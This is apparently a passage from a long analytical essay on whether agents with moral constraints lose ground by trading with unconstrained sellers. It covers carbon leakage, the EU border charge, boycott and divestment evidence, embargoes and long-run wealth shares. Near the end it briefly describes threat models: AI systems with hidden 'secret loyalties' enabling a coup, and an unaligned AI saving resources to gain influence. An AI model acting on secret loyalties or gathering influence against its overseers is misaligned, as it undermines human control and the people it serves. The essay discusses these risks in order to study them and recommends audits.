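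Competition from imports also makes it harder to pass the next rule, a ban on the farrowing crates in which farmers still confine sows around the time they give birth. An MP who wants to end the practice warned Parliament in July 2026 that moving too fast without financial support could replace British pork with imports produced to lower standards (Hansard, *Support for Pig Farmers*, 2026). One farmer had told him that a realistic change could take up to 15 years.

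### Carbon leakage

Defra told the committee that world trade rules do not let a country restrict imports solely because of their production methods. The EU has chosen a milder measure for carbon emissions, letting goods in but charging for the emissions from making them.

The EU and many other governments run *emissions trading systems*, which cap total emissions and require firms to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. These systems raise firms' costs compared with rivals elsewhere. If those rivals take over some of the production, some of the emissions move with it, which economists call *carbon leakage*. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 27%, a country that cuts 100 tonnes causes 27 more tonnes abroad, so world emissions fall by 73. Some leakage happens even when no production moves, because when one country burns less fuel,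 fuel gets cheaper and other countries burn more.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed both models and observed data. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu estimated leakage through trade in manufactured goods, using data from 2000 to 2020, in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*. The two papers report very different amounts of leakage:

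| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Models of trading systems (25 studies) | From −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27% |
| Data on manufacturing trade in 49 countries | Median of 3%, mean of 14% |
| Observed effect of trading systems on international trade (3 studies) | No statistically significant effect |
| Observed effect of trading systems on investment (4 studies) | A significant shift to places outside the system |

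A negative rate means emissions also fell elsewhere, for instance because cleaner technology spread. The mean for manufacturing is much higher than the median because a few cases have very high leakage, especially small open economies and industries such as basic metals.

Observed trade may have changed so little because governments protected their industries. Most of the trade studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable firms many free permits. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, suggests that such protection and low carbon prices can explain why researchers have found little leakage. If so, these studies are a poor guide to what would happen with high prices and no free permits. But price cannot be the whole explanation, because firms in China's pilot systems shifted investment elsewhere even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne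 on average.

The result on investment is the most worrying for long-run shares. A steelworks is hard to move, so trade may hardly change for years after a rule comes in. But if firms build their new plants elsewhere, the regulated region's share of production will fall as its old plants close. There is some evidence against such a shift, because firms covered by the systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at plants that the rules did not cover.

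### The EU border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which is meant to replace free permits, has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel and aluminium. Suppose making a tonne of steel abroad emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Leaving free permits aside, the importer owes €160. If the steelmaker has already paid €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the EU deducts €60, and the importer owes €100.

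The deduction gives other governments a reason to adopt the rule, because a government that charges for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Haas's *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026) reports that the EU published detailed rules for these deductions in November and recognised Turkey's carbon trading system. China's carbon market also counts, but only for permits that firms have paid for, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). This may encourage China to sell more permits instead of giving them away.

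Nobody yet knows how well the charge works, since no importer has bought a certificate. Sales begin on 1 February 2027 and will cover goods imported in 2026 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges reduced the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, which would leave most of the average 27%. A charge on imports also doesn't by itself help European firms compete abroad with unregulated rivals.

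The EU is now extending the rule in some ways and loosening it in others. The European Commission has proposed adding 180 products made from steel and aluminium (Silva, *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*, 2026). Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the charge by importing finished parts instead of metal. On 1 December 2026, governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

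But in July the Commission also proposed giving industry more free permits, and Peter Liese, the member of parliament leading work on the reform, did the same in September. In *EU ETS amendments*, a position paper for the climate campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) objects that both plans make the system less ambitious. Liese says industry needs the support to pay for cutting its emissions.

### Three outcomes compared

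| | Moneylending in England | Pork in Britain | Carbon in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kept the gain | The crown and courtiers took much of it from the lenders | Foreign farmers, shops and shoppers, in unknown proportions | Foreign rivals gained some business, and governments collected permit revenue |
| Did rule-bound producers lose share? | Yes, for about 50 years in lending against bonds | Yes, partly because of the rule | Little in observed trade, more in new investment |
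| What happened to the rule? | The crown extended it to Jews, while Christian lending grew | The EU adopted a weaker version | Other countries are adopting it while the EU debates loosening it |

EU permit auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (Silva, 2026). A government that sells permits collects this money from its own rule-bound firms, whereas the English crown collected it from the outsiders. Only the border charge applies to trade with the outsiders, and it has not raised any money yet.

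Sellers did not use their profits to gain control over the buyers in any of the three cases, but the buyers' side was far stronger from the start each time. A few thousand people could not have threatened the English crown, and Danish pig farmers have no means of ruling Britain. So these cases are good evidence that a strong government can contain a small group of sellers, but very weak evidence about sellers who grow rich enough to rival it.

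Whether supporters of a rule try to extend it to outside sellers seems to depend on the rule's purpose. The Church's ban on moneylending was partly meant to protect Christian souls, and Koyama notes that people thought it better for Jews to endanger their souls by lending than for Christians to do so. Hiring an outsider therefore solved that problem. But a pig suffers as much in a Danish stall as in a British one, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. People who care about these harms have a reason to press foreign producers to adopt the rule, and a large market gives them the means.

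Rule-bound producers who lose business have the opposite interest, because their quickest remedy is a weaker rule at home. British pig farmers want money or time before the next ban, and European industry may get more free permits. Like the Portuguese gun traders in West Africa, constrained agents may give up part of their moral constraint long before their share becomes small.

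## Whether refusing to buy slows the seller

Governments can tax an outside seller or shut it out, but most private buyers can only stop buying. How much that hurts the seller depends on what the seller does instead. In the price-list example, if A refuses to buy and B sits idle for the week, B loses its gain of 30. If B works for another customer that week and gains 20, B is only 10 worse off. A gives up its own gain of 30 in both cases.

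Refusing to buy also helps constrained agents only if buying would have hurt them. If sellers in the growth model held 90% of the wealth but took only half of the surplus from trade, a boycott would make their share of the wealth grow faster.

### How other buyers fill the gap

Suppose buyers take 1,000 stolen price lists a month at 50 each, and those who bought 30 of them stop. Sellers now have 30 lists too many, so the price falls. If each 1% fall leads the other buyers to take 1% more and sellers to supply 0.5% fewer, the price has to fall about 2%, to 49, to close the gap. The other buyers then take about 20 more lists and sellers supply 10 fewer, so total sales fall by only a third of the 30 lists the boycotters gave up.

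In general, the surviving fraction is

e / (e + b),

where e is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which sellers cut output when the price falls by 1%) and b is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases). Slave redemption follows the same formula in reverse, with extra purchases causing extra captures.

For long-run shares, the sellers' profit matters more than the number of lists. In the example, the price falls by 1 on every list, so sellers lose about 1,000 a month, or 33 for each list refused. The loss per list is the price divided by (e + b). If b stays at 1, the results are:

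| When the price falls by 1%, sellers supply | Lists prevented per 100 refused | Profit that sellers lose per list refused |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5% fewer | 33 | 33 |
| 2% fewer | 67 | 17 |
| 10% fewer | 91 | 5 |
| None, because they already sell at cost | 100 | 0 |

A boycott therefore takes the most money from sellers when it prevents the fewest lies. Sellers that can easily expand and contract, such as software that rents computers by the hour, belong near the bottom of the table. Refusing to buy from them prevents nearly one lie per list but hardly slows their growth, because competition has already removed most of their profit.

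Nearly all the money that sellers lose stays with the remaining buyers, because they pay less. If those buyers are also constrained agents, the constrained side gains. If they are unconstrained firms that hire liars only because their own staff are busy, the money moves from one unconstrained agent to another.

The offset also depends on how long the boycott lasts. The forum post *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* cites a book by an agriculture professor, which says that when someone gives up a pound of chicken, total consumption falls by 0.76 pounds on average. Another post, *How much does consumption affect production?*, argues that the long-run figure should be close to one because farmers will not keep selling at a loss. By its reasoning, if half of all chicken eaters became vegetarians, production would eventually fall by about half and the price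 would return to roughly its old level. Commenters objected that some farms have better locations than others, so costs rise as an industry expands. The post's author replied that large industries also have economies of scale, which lower costs. If the long-run figure is close to one, a lasting boycott prevents more wrongdoing each year than a brief one, but the sellers' yearly loss shrinks as some of them leave the trade.

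### How one buyer ought to reason

A single buyer in a large market has almost no effect on the price, but *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) showed that the buyer still affects how much other people buy in total. If the market is a thousand times larger, one buyer moves the price a thousandth as much, but a thousand times as many people respond. Other buyers therefore offset the same fraction of a refusal whether the buyer who refuses is tiny or large.

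A buyer who cares about results should weigh the harm that refusing would prevent. Suppose each list involves one lie, A would pay 30 to prevent a lie, and other buyers offset two-thirds of each refusal. Buying a list then does harm that A values at 10, so at a price of 50, A should buy any list worth more than 60 to it. A buyer who overlooked the offset would count the full 30 and buy only lists worth more than 80. A buyer who objected just as strongly to taking part in a lie, whatever other buyers did, would also buy only lists worth more than 80.

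Kaufmann and colleagues prove that buyers who reason correctly about the offset will still buy too much, even if each cares about the harm as much as society should. Each buyer gives its own restraint less weight because others will buy more in response, but nobody would be left to do so if all the buyers held back together.

Expectations can make this worse. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of holiday flights. If people expect others to fly further whenever fares drop, they see little point in staying close to home, and everyone flies far. People with the same preferences might all fly short distances if they expected others not to respond much to cheaper fares.

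Switching to a cleaner product may not reduce harm at all. If A hires honest market researchers instead of B, the researchers' price rises, which may push another firm towards stolen lists. When buyers find two products equally useful, there is always an equilibrium in which both cost the same and one buyer's switch leaves the total harm unchanged. Trammell (2024), in *Ethical Consumerism*, found that a consumer can even have reason to buy less of every good that she wants the economy to produce more of.

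Kaufmann and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 American consumers about goods such as fuel, meat and flights. On average, 54% thought that a change in their own consumption would change total consumption by the same amount, and 38% expected a smaller effect, with most of these expecting none. When asked what they would pay to reduce harms such as carbon emissions, half would pay only if the total fell, while 19% would pay just as much if it did not. Many people thus care about results but overlook the offset, so they may refuse to buy more often than their own values would justify.

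Kaufmann and colleagues advise people who care about these harms to change what they buy, since the effect of doing so is only partly offset, but they think only wider reforms can solve the problem. They also warn that the offset probably works differently when a seller has market power, especially if it spends its profits on something harmful, such as supporting an oppressive regime. A seller that uses its profits to outgrow its customers is a similar case.

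### What happens when investors and banks withdraw

The best measurements of whether other buyers replace those who refuse come from finance. An investor who sells shares in a coal company takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys them. The sale can hurt the company only indirectly, for example by lowering the share price, which raises the company's *cost of capital*, the return it must offer to attract new money.

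Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated that this effect is tiny. They compared a market where all investors are alike with one where some refuse to hold objectionable shares. The cost of capital of the shunned firms, relative to the others, rises by approximately

m × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²).

Berk and van Binsbergen set m, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, at 6%. They set D, the fraction of the market that the objectors shun, at 27%, and g, the fraction of wealth that the objectors own, at 2%. They set ρ, the correlation between the returns on shunned and other shares, at 0.93. The rise is then 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised $100 million would pay an extra $4,400 a year.

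The effect is small because the objectors own little and because the two kinds of shares rise and fall together. Other investors can replace one kind with the other at little extra risk, so they need only a very small discount to buy the shares objectors avoid. Berk and van Binsbergen think objectors would have to own more than 80% of the market to make a real difference. They also studied companies that joined or left a well-known index of responsible firms. Share prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

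This estimate assumes that all other investors are ready to buy whatever the objectors sell. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, point out that many funds simply track the whole market and do not buy more when a share gets cheaper. The remaining investors have to absorb everything, and they demand a larger discount. The results depend heavily on how many such investors there are:

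| Assumptions | Rise in cost of capital, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen, objectors own 2% | 0.44 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, objectors own 33% | about 11 |
| Cheng and colleagues, few objectors and many active investors | 1–2 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 15% objectors and few active investors | 18–24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30% objectors and few active investors | 41–49 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 15% objectors, few active investors and large climate risks | 93–136 |

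Studies of actual share returns also have conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues cite one that found an extra return of 2.5 percentage points a year on alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, and another that found only weak effects from the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Shunned shares may also return more because they are riskier, so a high return does not show that shunning caused it.

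Banks are harder to replace than shareholders, because a new bank has to learn about the borrower from scratch. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied banks that promised to limit or stop lending to the coal industry, and that had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt. Firms that had relied more on banks with strict policies later borrowed less, by 20% a year for each standard deviation of exposure, and there was little sign that other lenders filled the gap. Coal-fired power stations owned by more exposed firms were more likely to close. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented a gigaton of emissions, but the published version lowers this to 0.62 gigatons.

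Other withdrawals of credit had little effect. Green and Vallee cite research showing that borrowers affected by Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign, fully replaced their lenders. Green and Vallee attribute the difference to the small number of banks involved. Banks can also promise to restrict lending without doing so. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined bank policies against mining companies that blast the tops off mountains to reach coal, and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining.

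Refusing to buy can backfire even when it raises a seller's costs. Hartzmark and Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2026) that polluting firms pollute considerably more when their financing gets more expensive. Similarly, armed groups in Congo looted more after mineral buyers withdrew. A seller that loses buyers might therefore grow more slowly but do more harm.

A customer who stops buying directly reduces the seller's revenue, so these studies probably understate the effect of a boycott of the same size. But customers are also replaceable, and the contrast between coal and Operation Choke Point suggests that the effect of each withdrawal depends on how many others withdraw.

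### One hundred buyers

An example with invented numbers illustrates why buyers might keep buying even when it hurts them all. Suppose there are 100 constrained agents, and each can make one purchase. A purchase gives its buyer 1 unit but helps the seller grow, which reduces the future influence of constrained agents as a class by 1.5 units. The buyer bears a hundredth of that loss, or 0.015, and comes out 0.985 ahead. The other 99 lose 1.485 between them, so the class has a net loss of 0.5.

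| Number who refuse | Result for each refuser | Result for each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1.485 | −0.485 |
| 67 | −0.495 | +0.505 |
| 99 | −0.015 | +0.985 |
| 100 | 0 | – |

Each agent does better by buying, whatever the others do. But if they all buy, each ends up 0.5 worse off than if nobody had bought.

An agreement can change this by making each agent's refusal depend on the others'. A group of 67 loses 67 × 0.015, or just over 1, from each purchase, so its members gain slightly by refusing together. A smaller group would lose by refusing. But the 33 agents outside the agreement gain far more, so every agent would prefer to be outside it. In a group of exactly 67, each member has a reason to stay, because if it left, the other 66 would no longer benefit from the agreement. If all 100 have joined, a member can leave and hope the rest keep refusing.

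Acting together can also make each refusal more effective. Suppose that when B loses a single customer, it finds a replacement outside the class and recovers two thirds of the lost profit. One refusal then saves the class only 0.5, while the refuser gives up 1, so even a buyer who cared as much about the others as about itself should buy. But if all 100 refuse and B cannot find that many new customers, each refusal saves the full 1.5. A buyer could therefore reasonably keep buying while campaigning for an embargo.

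The better an embargo works, the more a member gains by breaking it. If B has no other customers, it might sell the price list for 41, just above its cost of 40. A would then gain 59 instead of 30. The other members might never find out about a secret trade, and even if they did, the threat of punishment would deter A only if enough of them were willing to carry it out.

The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 show how hard it is to maintain an embargo. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) report that governments in the coalition took almost a year to reduce their purchases of Russian oil and gas, and that enforcement was difficult from the start. Meanwhile, India bought discounted Russian oil. Many European governments cut fuel taxes to help drivers, which raised demand for oil. Gars, Spiro and Wachtmeister (2022), in *The effect of European fuel-tax cuts on the oil income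 of Russia*, estimated that a cut of €0.20 a litre across the EU would raise Russia's oil profits by about €8 million a day.

Buyers who act together can also keep buying but take more of the gain. A 2022 paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated the effects of an EU tax on imports of Russian gas, which Russia could not easily sell elsewhere. The tax best for Europe would cut the net revenues of Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, by about half. European prices would rise by only half of the tax, and the tax revenue would more than compensate consumers. A higher tax, chosen to hurt Russia, would cut Gazprom's revenues to a quarter of their original level. Constrained agents could similarly agree on a maximum price for a stolen list, so that B could not turn to one of them who would pay more.

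The effect of one buyer's restraint also depends on the design of a partial agreement. If members cap total purchases, a buyer who holds back leaves room for another to buy more. With a fixed tax on each purchase, total purchases still fall by part of the amount that buyer gave up. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore favour taxes over caps in a closed market, although trade with unregulated producers can make caps the better choice.

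### Buyers outgrow refusers

So far, every constrained agent has been a potential buyer. But some people who refuse to lie also refuse to pay for lies. These refusers get none of the gain from the trade, so in the growth model buyers outgrow them by

(1 − θ)σx

a year. With the earlier values of 4% for σ and an equal split, that is 0.2% a year when sellers hold 10% of the wealth, and 1% when they hold half. Suppose the growth gap is again 1% a year, and refusers start with half of the constrained agents' wealth:

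| | Sellers | Buyers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Year 100 | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| Year 200 | 60% | 32% | 8% |

When only some constrained agents refuse to buy, the sellers' share is 36% in year 100, compared with 44% if all constrained agents bought and 23% if none did. By year 200, the sellers' share is 60%, compared with 63% if all bought and 45% if none did, so refusing has lost most of its effect. The refusers' share has shrunk, so they keep a smaller part of the market from the sellers. They have also given up gains that would have helped constrained agents as a whole keep pace.

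Over the same period, buyers' share of constrained agents' wealth rises from a half to four fifths. The constraint that survives best is therefore the one that lets agents buy lies from others. This shift raises the demand for lies, but someone who counted only the agents who never lie themselves would miss it.

Buyers who refuse may also pay more for honest substitutes. In Kaufmann and colleagues' model, people who follow a rule against the dirty product can bid up the price of a clean one in limited supply, which enriches its suppliers at the buyers' expense. If those suppliers are also constrained agents, such as honest market researchers, the extra money at least stays among constrained agents.

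### What refusers might gain in return

The best reply to this argument is that refusing may benefit the refuser in other ways. An agent that never hires liars keeps its reputation for honesty, which may win it customers and cheaper loans. Refusers might also attract allies, because an agent that has turned down profitable purchases is a more credible partner in an embargo than one that has only promised to turn them down. Refusers could also trade with each other on better terms if they needed fewer checks and guarantees.

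No study has measured whether people who refuse to outsource wrongdoing earn such a premium. In the model, refusers would keep pace with buyers if their reputation added 0.2% a year to their growth at the start, rising to 1.2% by year 200. Keeping pace with sellers would take about 1.9% a year at the start. Premiums of this size are conceivable. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) found that since 2016 environmentally friendly firms have believed their cost of capital to be one percentage point lower than other firms believe theirs to be. But that is a reward for running a cleaner business, and a firm could earn it while still buying from dirty suppliers.

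Refusers could survive as a small minority if their premium grew as they became rarer. But customers would need to be able to tell them from agents that buy in secret, because a secret buyer could otherwise earn the same premium and also have the stolen price list.

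## When a shift in shares lasts, and who could stop it

Trade can make agents with moral constraints richer while their share of wealth falls. Whether they should mind depends on what that share will later determine, and on whether anything stops the shift before then.

### Does the share matter if everyone is richer?

Christiano thought that humans care about their fraction of influence over the future, not only about how rich they are. Davidson and his co-author were not sure why humans should care about this fraction. In a footnote to their 2020 post, they guessed that it matters because resources are finite, so more influence for one side means less for the other.

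Christiano gave a fuller reason when he set out the strategy-stealing assumption. Most of the resources anyone will ever use are in distant stars, and nothing people do now changes the number of stars. Settling space sooner would secure slightly more of them, but our decisions change the date of settlement only by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So unless present choices cause extinction, they mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences gets.

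The price-list example shows when a loss of share outweighs a gain in wealth. Suppose a trade raises the wealth of A's type from 900 out of a total of 1,000 to 930 out of 1,060, and the two types later divide an unclaimed prize in proportion to their wealth. A's type gains 30 from the trade but gets less of the prize, about 2 less if the prize is worth 100 and about 226 less if it is worth 10,000. The loss exceeds the gain when the prize is worth more than about 1,325, a third more than everything the two types owned at the start. On Christiano's picture of the stars, the prize is vastly larger than that.

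Political scientists had a similar argument about states. Realists held that a state will turn down a profitable deal if its rival would profit more, while their opponents thought states mostly care about their own gains. In 1991 Robert Powell showed that states with the same aims could behave in either way. In his model, two states that care only about their own final payoffs first decide how freely to trade, and can then go to war. If war costs little enough to be tempting, a state avoids deals that favor its rival, because the rival might then attack it. If war costs too much, unequal gains are harmless and the states cooperate. A should therefore care more about its share when there is more danger that B will turn its profits into force.

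Some goods can only be divided, so every gain in them is relative. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a settlement between India and China that left the status quo in place. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The essay recommends Powell's work and concludes that the labels "absolute gains" and "relative gains" obscure more than they reveal.

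Powell later found that the risk of war depends on the gap between how much power each side has and how much it already gets. If B's type holds three quarters of the wealth and three quarters of everything else, fighting would gain it little. The risk is greater if A's type still holds most of the land or the votes, because B's type could take by force what it has not been able to buy.

Also in 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are many parties. Suppose a trade gives the buyer 10 and the seller 20. If they are the only two agents and start with 100 each, the buyer's share falls from 50% to 48%. If there are ten such agents, the buyer's share rises from 10% to 10.7%, because it moves ahead of the eight agents outside the trade, even though it falls behind the seller.

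That is reassuring for the buyer but not for constrained agents as a group. If the other eight are also constrained, the group's share falls from 90% to 88.3%, and agents that took no part in the trade bear the loss. Having many parties therefore makes each buyer more willing to trade, which is the problem that the hundred buyers faced. But it may also make a war between the two types less likely. Bostrom saw no reason to expect all the efficient agents to fight on one side and all the less efficient ones on the other. Alliances would probably be mixed, and some of the less efficient agents might end up in the winning one. Their safety would be guaranteed if the alliance's members could bind themselves permanently.

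### Whether selection has enough time

Even a small growth gap leads to dominance if it lasts forever. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, argued that in space such a gap would not last long enough. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, that start to spread through an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

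Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to go. Their probes, which build copies of themselves at each stop, must carry instructions for what to do at the end. But a probe needs an enormous store of technical knowledge anyway, and the extra instructions might add a billionth to it. Since data makes up little of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the instructions would slow the probes by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, less than the effect of ordinary bad luck such as meteorite impacts.

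In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But space is expanding, so probes can reach only the galaxies within some billions of light-years, and the race ends before the handicap adds up to much. Hanson agreed, provided that the patient side first competes as aggressively as everyone else, which he thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding it in a person.

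The argument depends on the handicap being extremely small. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, can reach everything within 10 billion light-years, and keep whatever they reach first. Ignoring the expansion of space during the journey, simple geometry gives the slower side these shares:

| The slower side's speed is lower by | Its share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion (Shulman's guess) | just under 50% |
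| 1 part in 10 billion | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | about 0.01% |

No place is more than 10 light-years closer to one civilization than to the other, so the slower side loses every place far enough away that its lower speed would leave it more than 10 light-years behind. If it were 1% slower, it would get a region only about 1,000 light-years across. A head start of four days would be enough to make up for the lower speed of Shulman's Eudaimonians, but a civilization that was 1% slower would need a head start of 100 million years.

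Shulman's argument therefore works for a small fixed burden, such as carrying extra instructions, but not for a ban on productive acts. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn whole star systems for speed early on, as the Locusts would, because this would leave more resources for happy lives later. An agent with a rule against destroying certain worlds could not burn those worlds, however patient it was.

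Such a rule can also slow growth long before anyone launches a probe. But here, too, there is a limit to how much a handicap can compound. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so energy use can double about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's whole output. If the unconstrained start with 10% of the wealth and the two types never trade, this is where they stand after 44 doublings of their own wealth:

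| Growth rate of the constrained, compared with the unconstrained | Unconstrained share |
|---|---|
| 1% lower (2.97% a year instead of 3%) | 13% |
| 5% lower | 34% |
| 10% lower | 70% |
| 25% lower (3% a year instead of 4%) | 99.6% |

Faster doubling would bring the same results sooner. Within the solar system, agents without scruples come to dominate if scruples slow the other agents' growth by a quarter, but never if they slow it by a hundredth. The last row has the same growth gap as the earlier worked example, 1% a year. Outsourcing can reduce such a handicap if the buyer gets enough of the surplus, but agents that can keep a star system for themselves are unlikely to sell it.

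Selection has sometimes had enough time to spread a way of life that most people would probably not have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but an area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer.

Assadi also explains that competition may seem weaker today because technology changes so fast that a practice may lose its advantage before it has spread everywhere. For example, willingness to forge documents might be an advantage for thirty years, then become useless once forgeries are easy to detect. If technology eventually stops improving, advantageous practices will have enough time to spread everywhere. By then, however, it might already be impossible for anyone to change the shares.

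### If the shares freeze early

Values change when people die and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a human can, could end this. An institution run by such systems could keep a detailed record of its founders' values and follow them faithfully for millions of years, perhaps trillions. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, little except an outside force could remove it. According to Assadi, this might work because AI systems do not age, error-correcting codes can protect their goals from copying mistakes, and someone can restore an earlier version if the goals drift anyway.

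A freeze might also happen unintentionally. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the values people build into AI-run institutions now could outlast later changes in moral opinion. A system that follows the values of 2026 might work against what people want by 2050. This is a forecast about institutions that do not exist yet, and its timing is a guess. But if it is right, the agents that are rich and influential when these systems are built will have a lasting advantage.

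The growth model shows why the date of a freeze matters so much. The table below uses the earlier equal-split example. The last column shows how much of the effect of one extra payment to the sellers in year 0 remains, as a fraction of the original effect in log-odds.

| Shares freeze in year | Unconstrained share without trade | Unconstrained share with trade | Effect of an early payment that remains |
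|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 26% | 75% |
| 100 | 23% | 44% | 48% |
| 220 | 50% | 65% | 15% |
| 500 | 94% | 74% | 2% |

If the shares never freeze, early payments hardly matter, because the share approaches 75% wherever it starts. If they freeze early, most of the effect of those payments lasts. Trade itself leaves agents with moral constraints with a smaller share only if the freeze comes within about the first three centuries.

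People who expect AI to make the distribution of power permanent within decades therefore have much more reason to worry about today's purchases than people who expect competition to last a thousand years. They should also pay more attention to the seller's cut, because the long-run benefits of trade would not have time to arrive.

But a freeze might not preserve the shares that exist when it happens. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to a totalitarian regime. One is through AI systems with secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to favour someone. A small group could then go from holding 5% of the wealth to holding all of the power overnight. Outsourcing might contribute to this if constrained agents hand sensitive work to AI systems whose loyalties they cannot check. The essay recommends audits for secret loyalties, which would protect a buyer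 better than a lower price would.

### What a majority could do

Christiano thought that a majority can stop a minority without having to match everything it does. He also considered a minority that saves more. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on long-run influence, and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with nearly 10% of the influence. He suggested that the majority could undo this by taxing savers.

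We can use the growth model to estimate how large such a tax would have to be. Suppose a government taxes the wealth of the unconstrained and gives the money to the constrained, who reinvest it. Without trade, a tax of 0.9% a year would hold the unconstrained's share at 10%. If the two types trade and split the surplus equally, the tax would have to be 2.3% a year. Medieval English kings took a far larger percentage from moneylenders in some years, so a strong government could probably collect such a tax from a small group.

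Getting a majority to agree to the tax may be harder, because many of its members buy from the taxed sellers and would bear some of the tax through higher prices. The government would also have to find out who is unconstrained, which is difficult when both sides of a trade keep it secret. A government whose scruples rule out spying and using informers might have to hire people without those scruples to find out whom to tax.

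Waiting makes enforcement more dangerous. Christiano pointed out that 1% of agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and that the other 99% cannot make the same threat if they care about the world. A reader of Carlsmith's talk raised an extreme version. If it is physically possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached, then a majority's larger share would not help much, because an agent with very few resources could end everything unless someone policed all of space.

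### A single authority and its dangers

A government that restrains its own unscrupulous agents may fall behind governments that do not. If a country taxes its most competitive agents, selection starts again among countries, and those that tax nobody grow faster. Countries that foresee this may drop the policy before they lose anything, as the Portuguese dropped their ban on selling guns. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control this kind of evolution. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can be less productive without being overtaken.

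A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom thought it hopeless to rely on preventing efficient but joyless agents from appearing, since some people would already choose to become like that if they could. He preferred to change the incentives. In his example, minds become more efficient by handing their own functions to outside modules, and a tax on this would be better than a ban because the practice would continue where it was most useful. A tax on forbidden work could similarly let A buy the few price lists that are worth far more than they cost, while slowing the growth of B's type.

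Assadi names two alternatives to a world government. States could coordinate closely enough to stop one another from doing things that are profitable but unwanted, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance that competition decides the future at 12.5% or more. To bring that minimum below 1%, they would have to give each about an 80% chance.

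How much competition should be limited also depends on how easy defence will be in space. Carlsmith thought that the best futures would require some limits, at least on locust-like agents. One reader replied under his talk that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. A civilization that reaches a star system first could then hold it with a small part of its resources. On this estimate, leaving the locusts completely unchecked would reduce the expected value of the future by only about 20%. When others asked what the 80% was based on, the reader answered that attackers have to cross enormous distances, but conceded that the most efficient structures in space might also be easy targets.

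This estimate seems too optimistic for agents with costly scruples, because strong defences also protect whatever the locusts reach first. If the others are slower by more than about one part in a billion, the geometry above implies that the locusts reach most of the universe first, without a battle, and the others cannot take any of it back. The 20% figure therefore assumes that Shulman is right about the size of the handicap.

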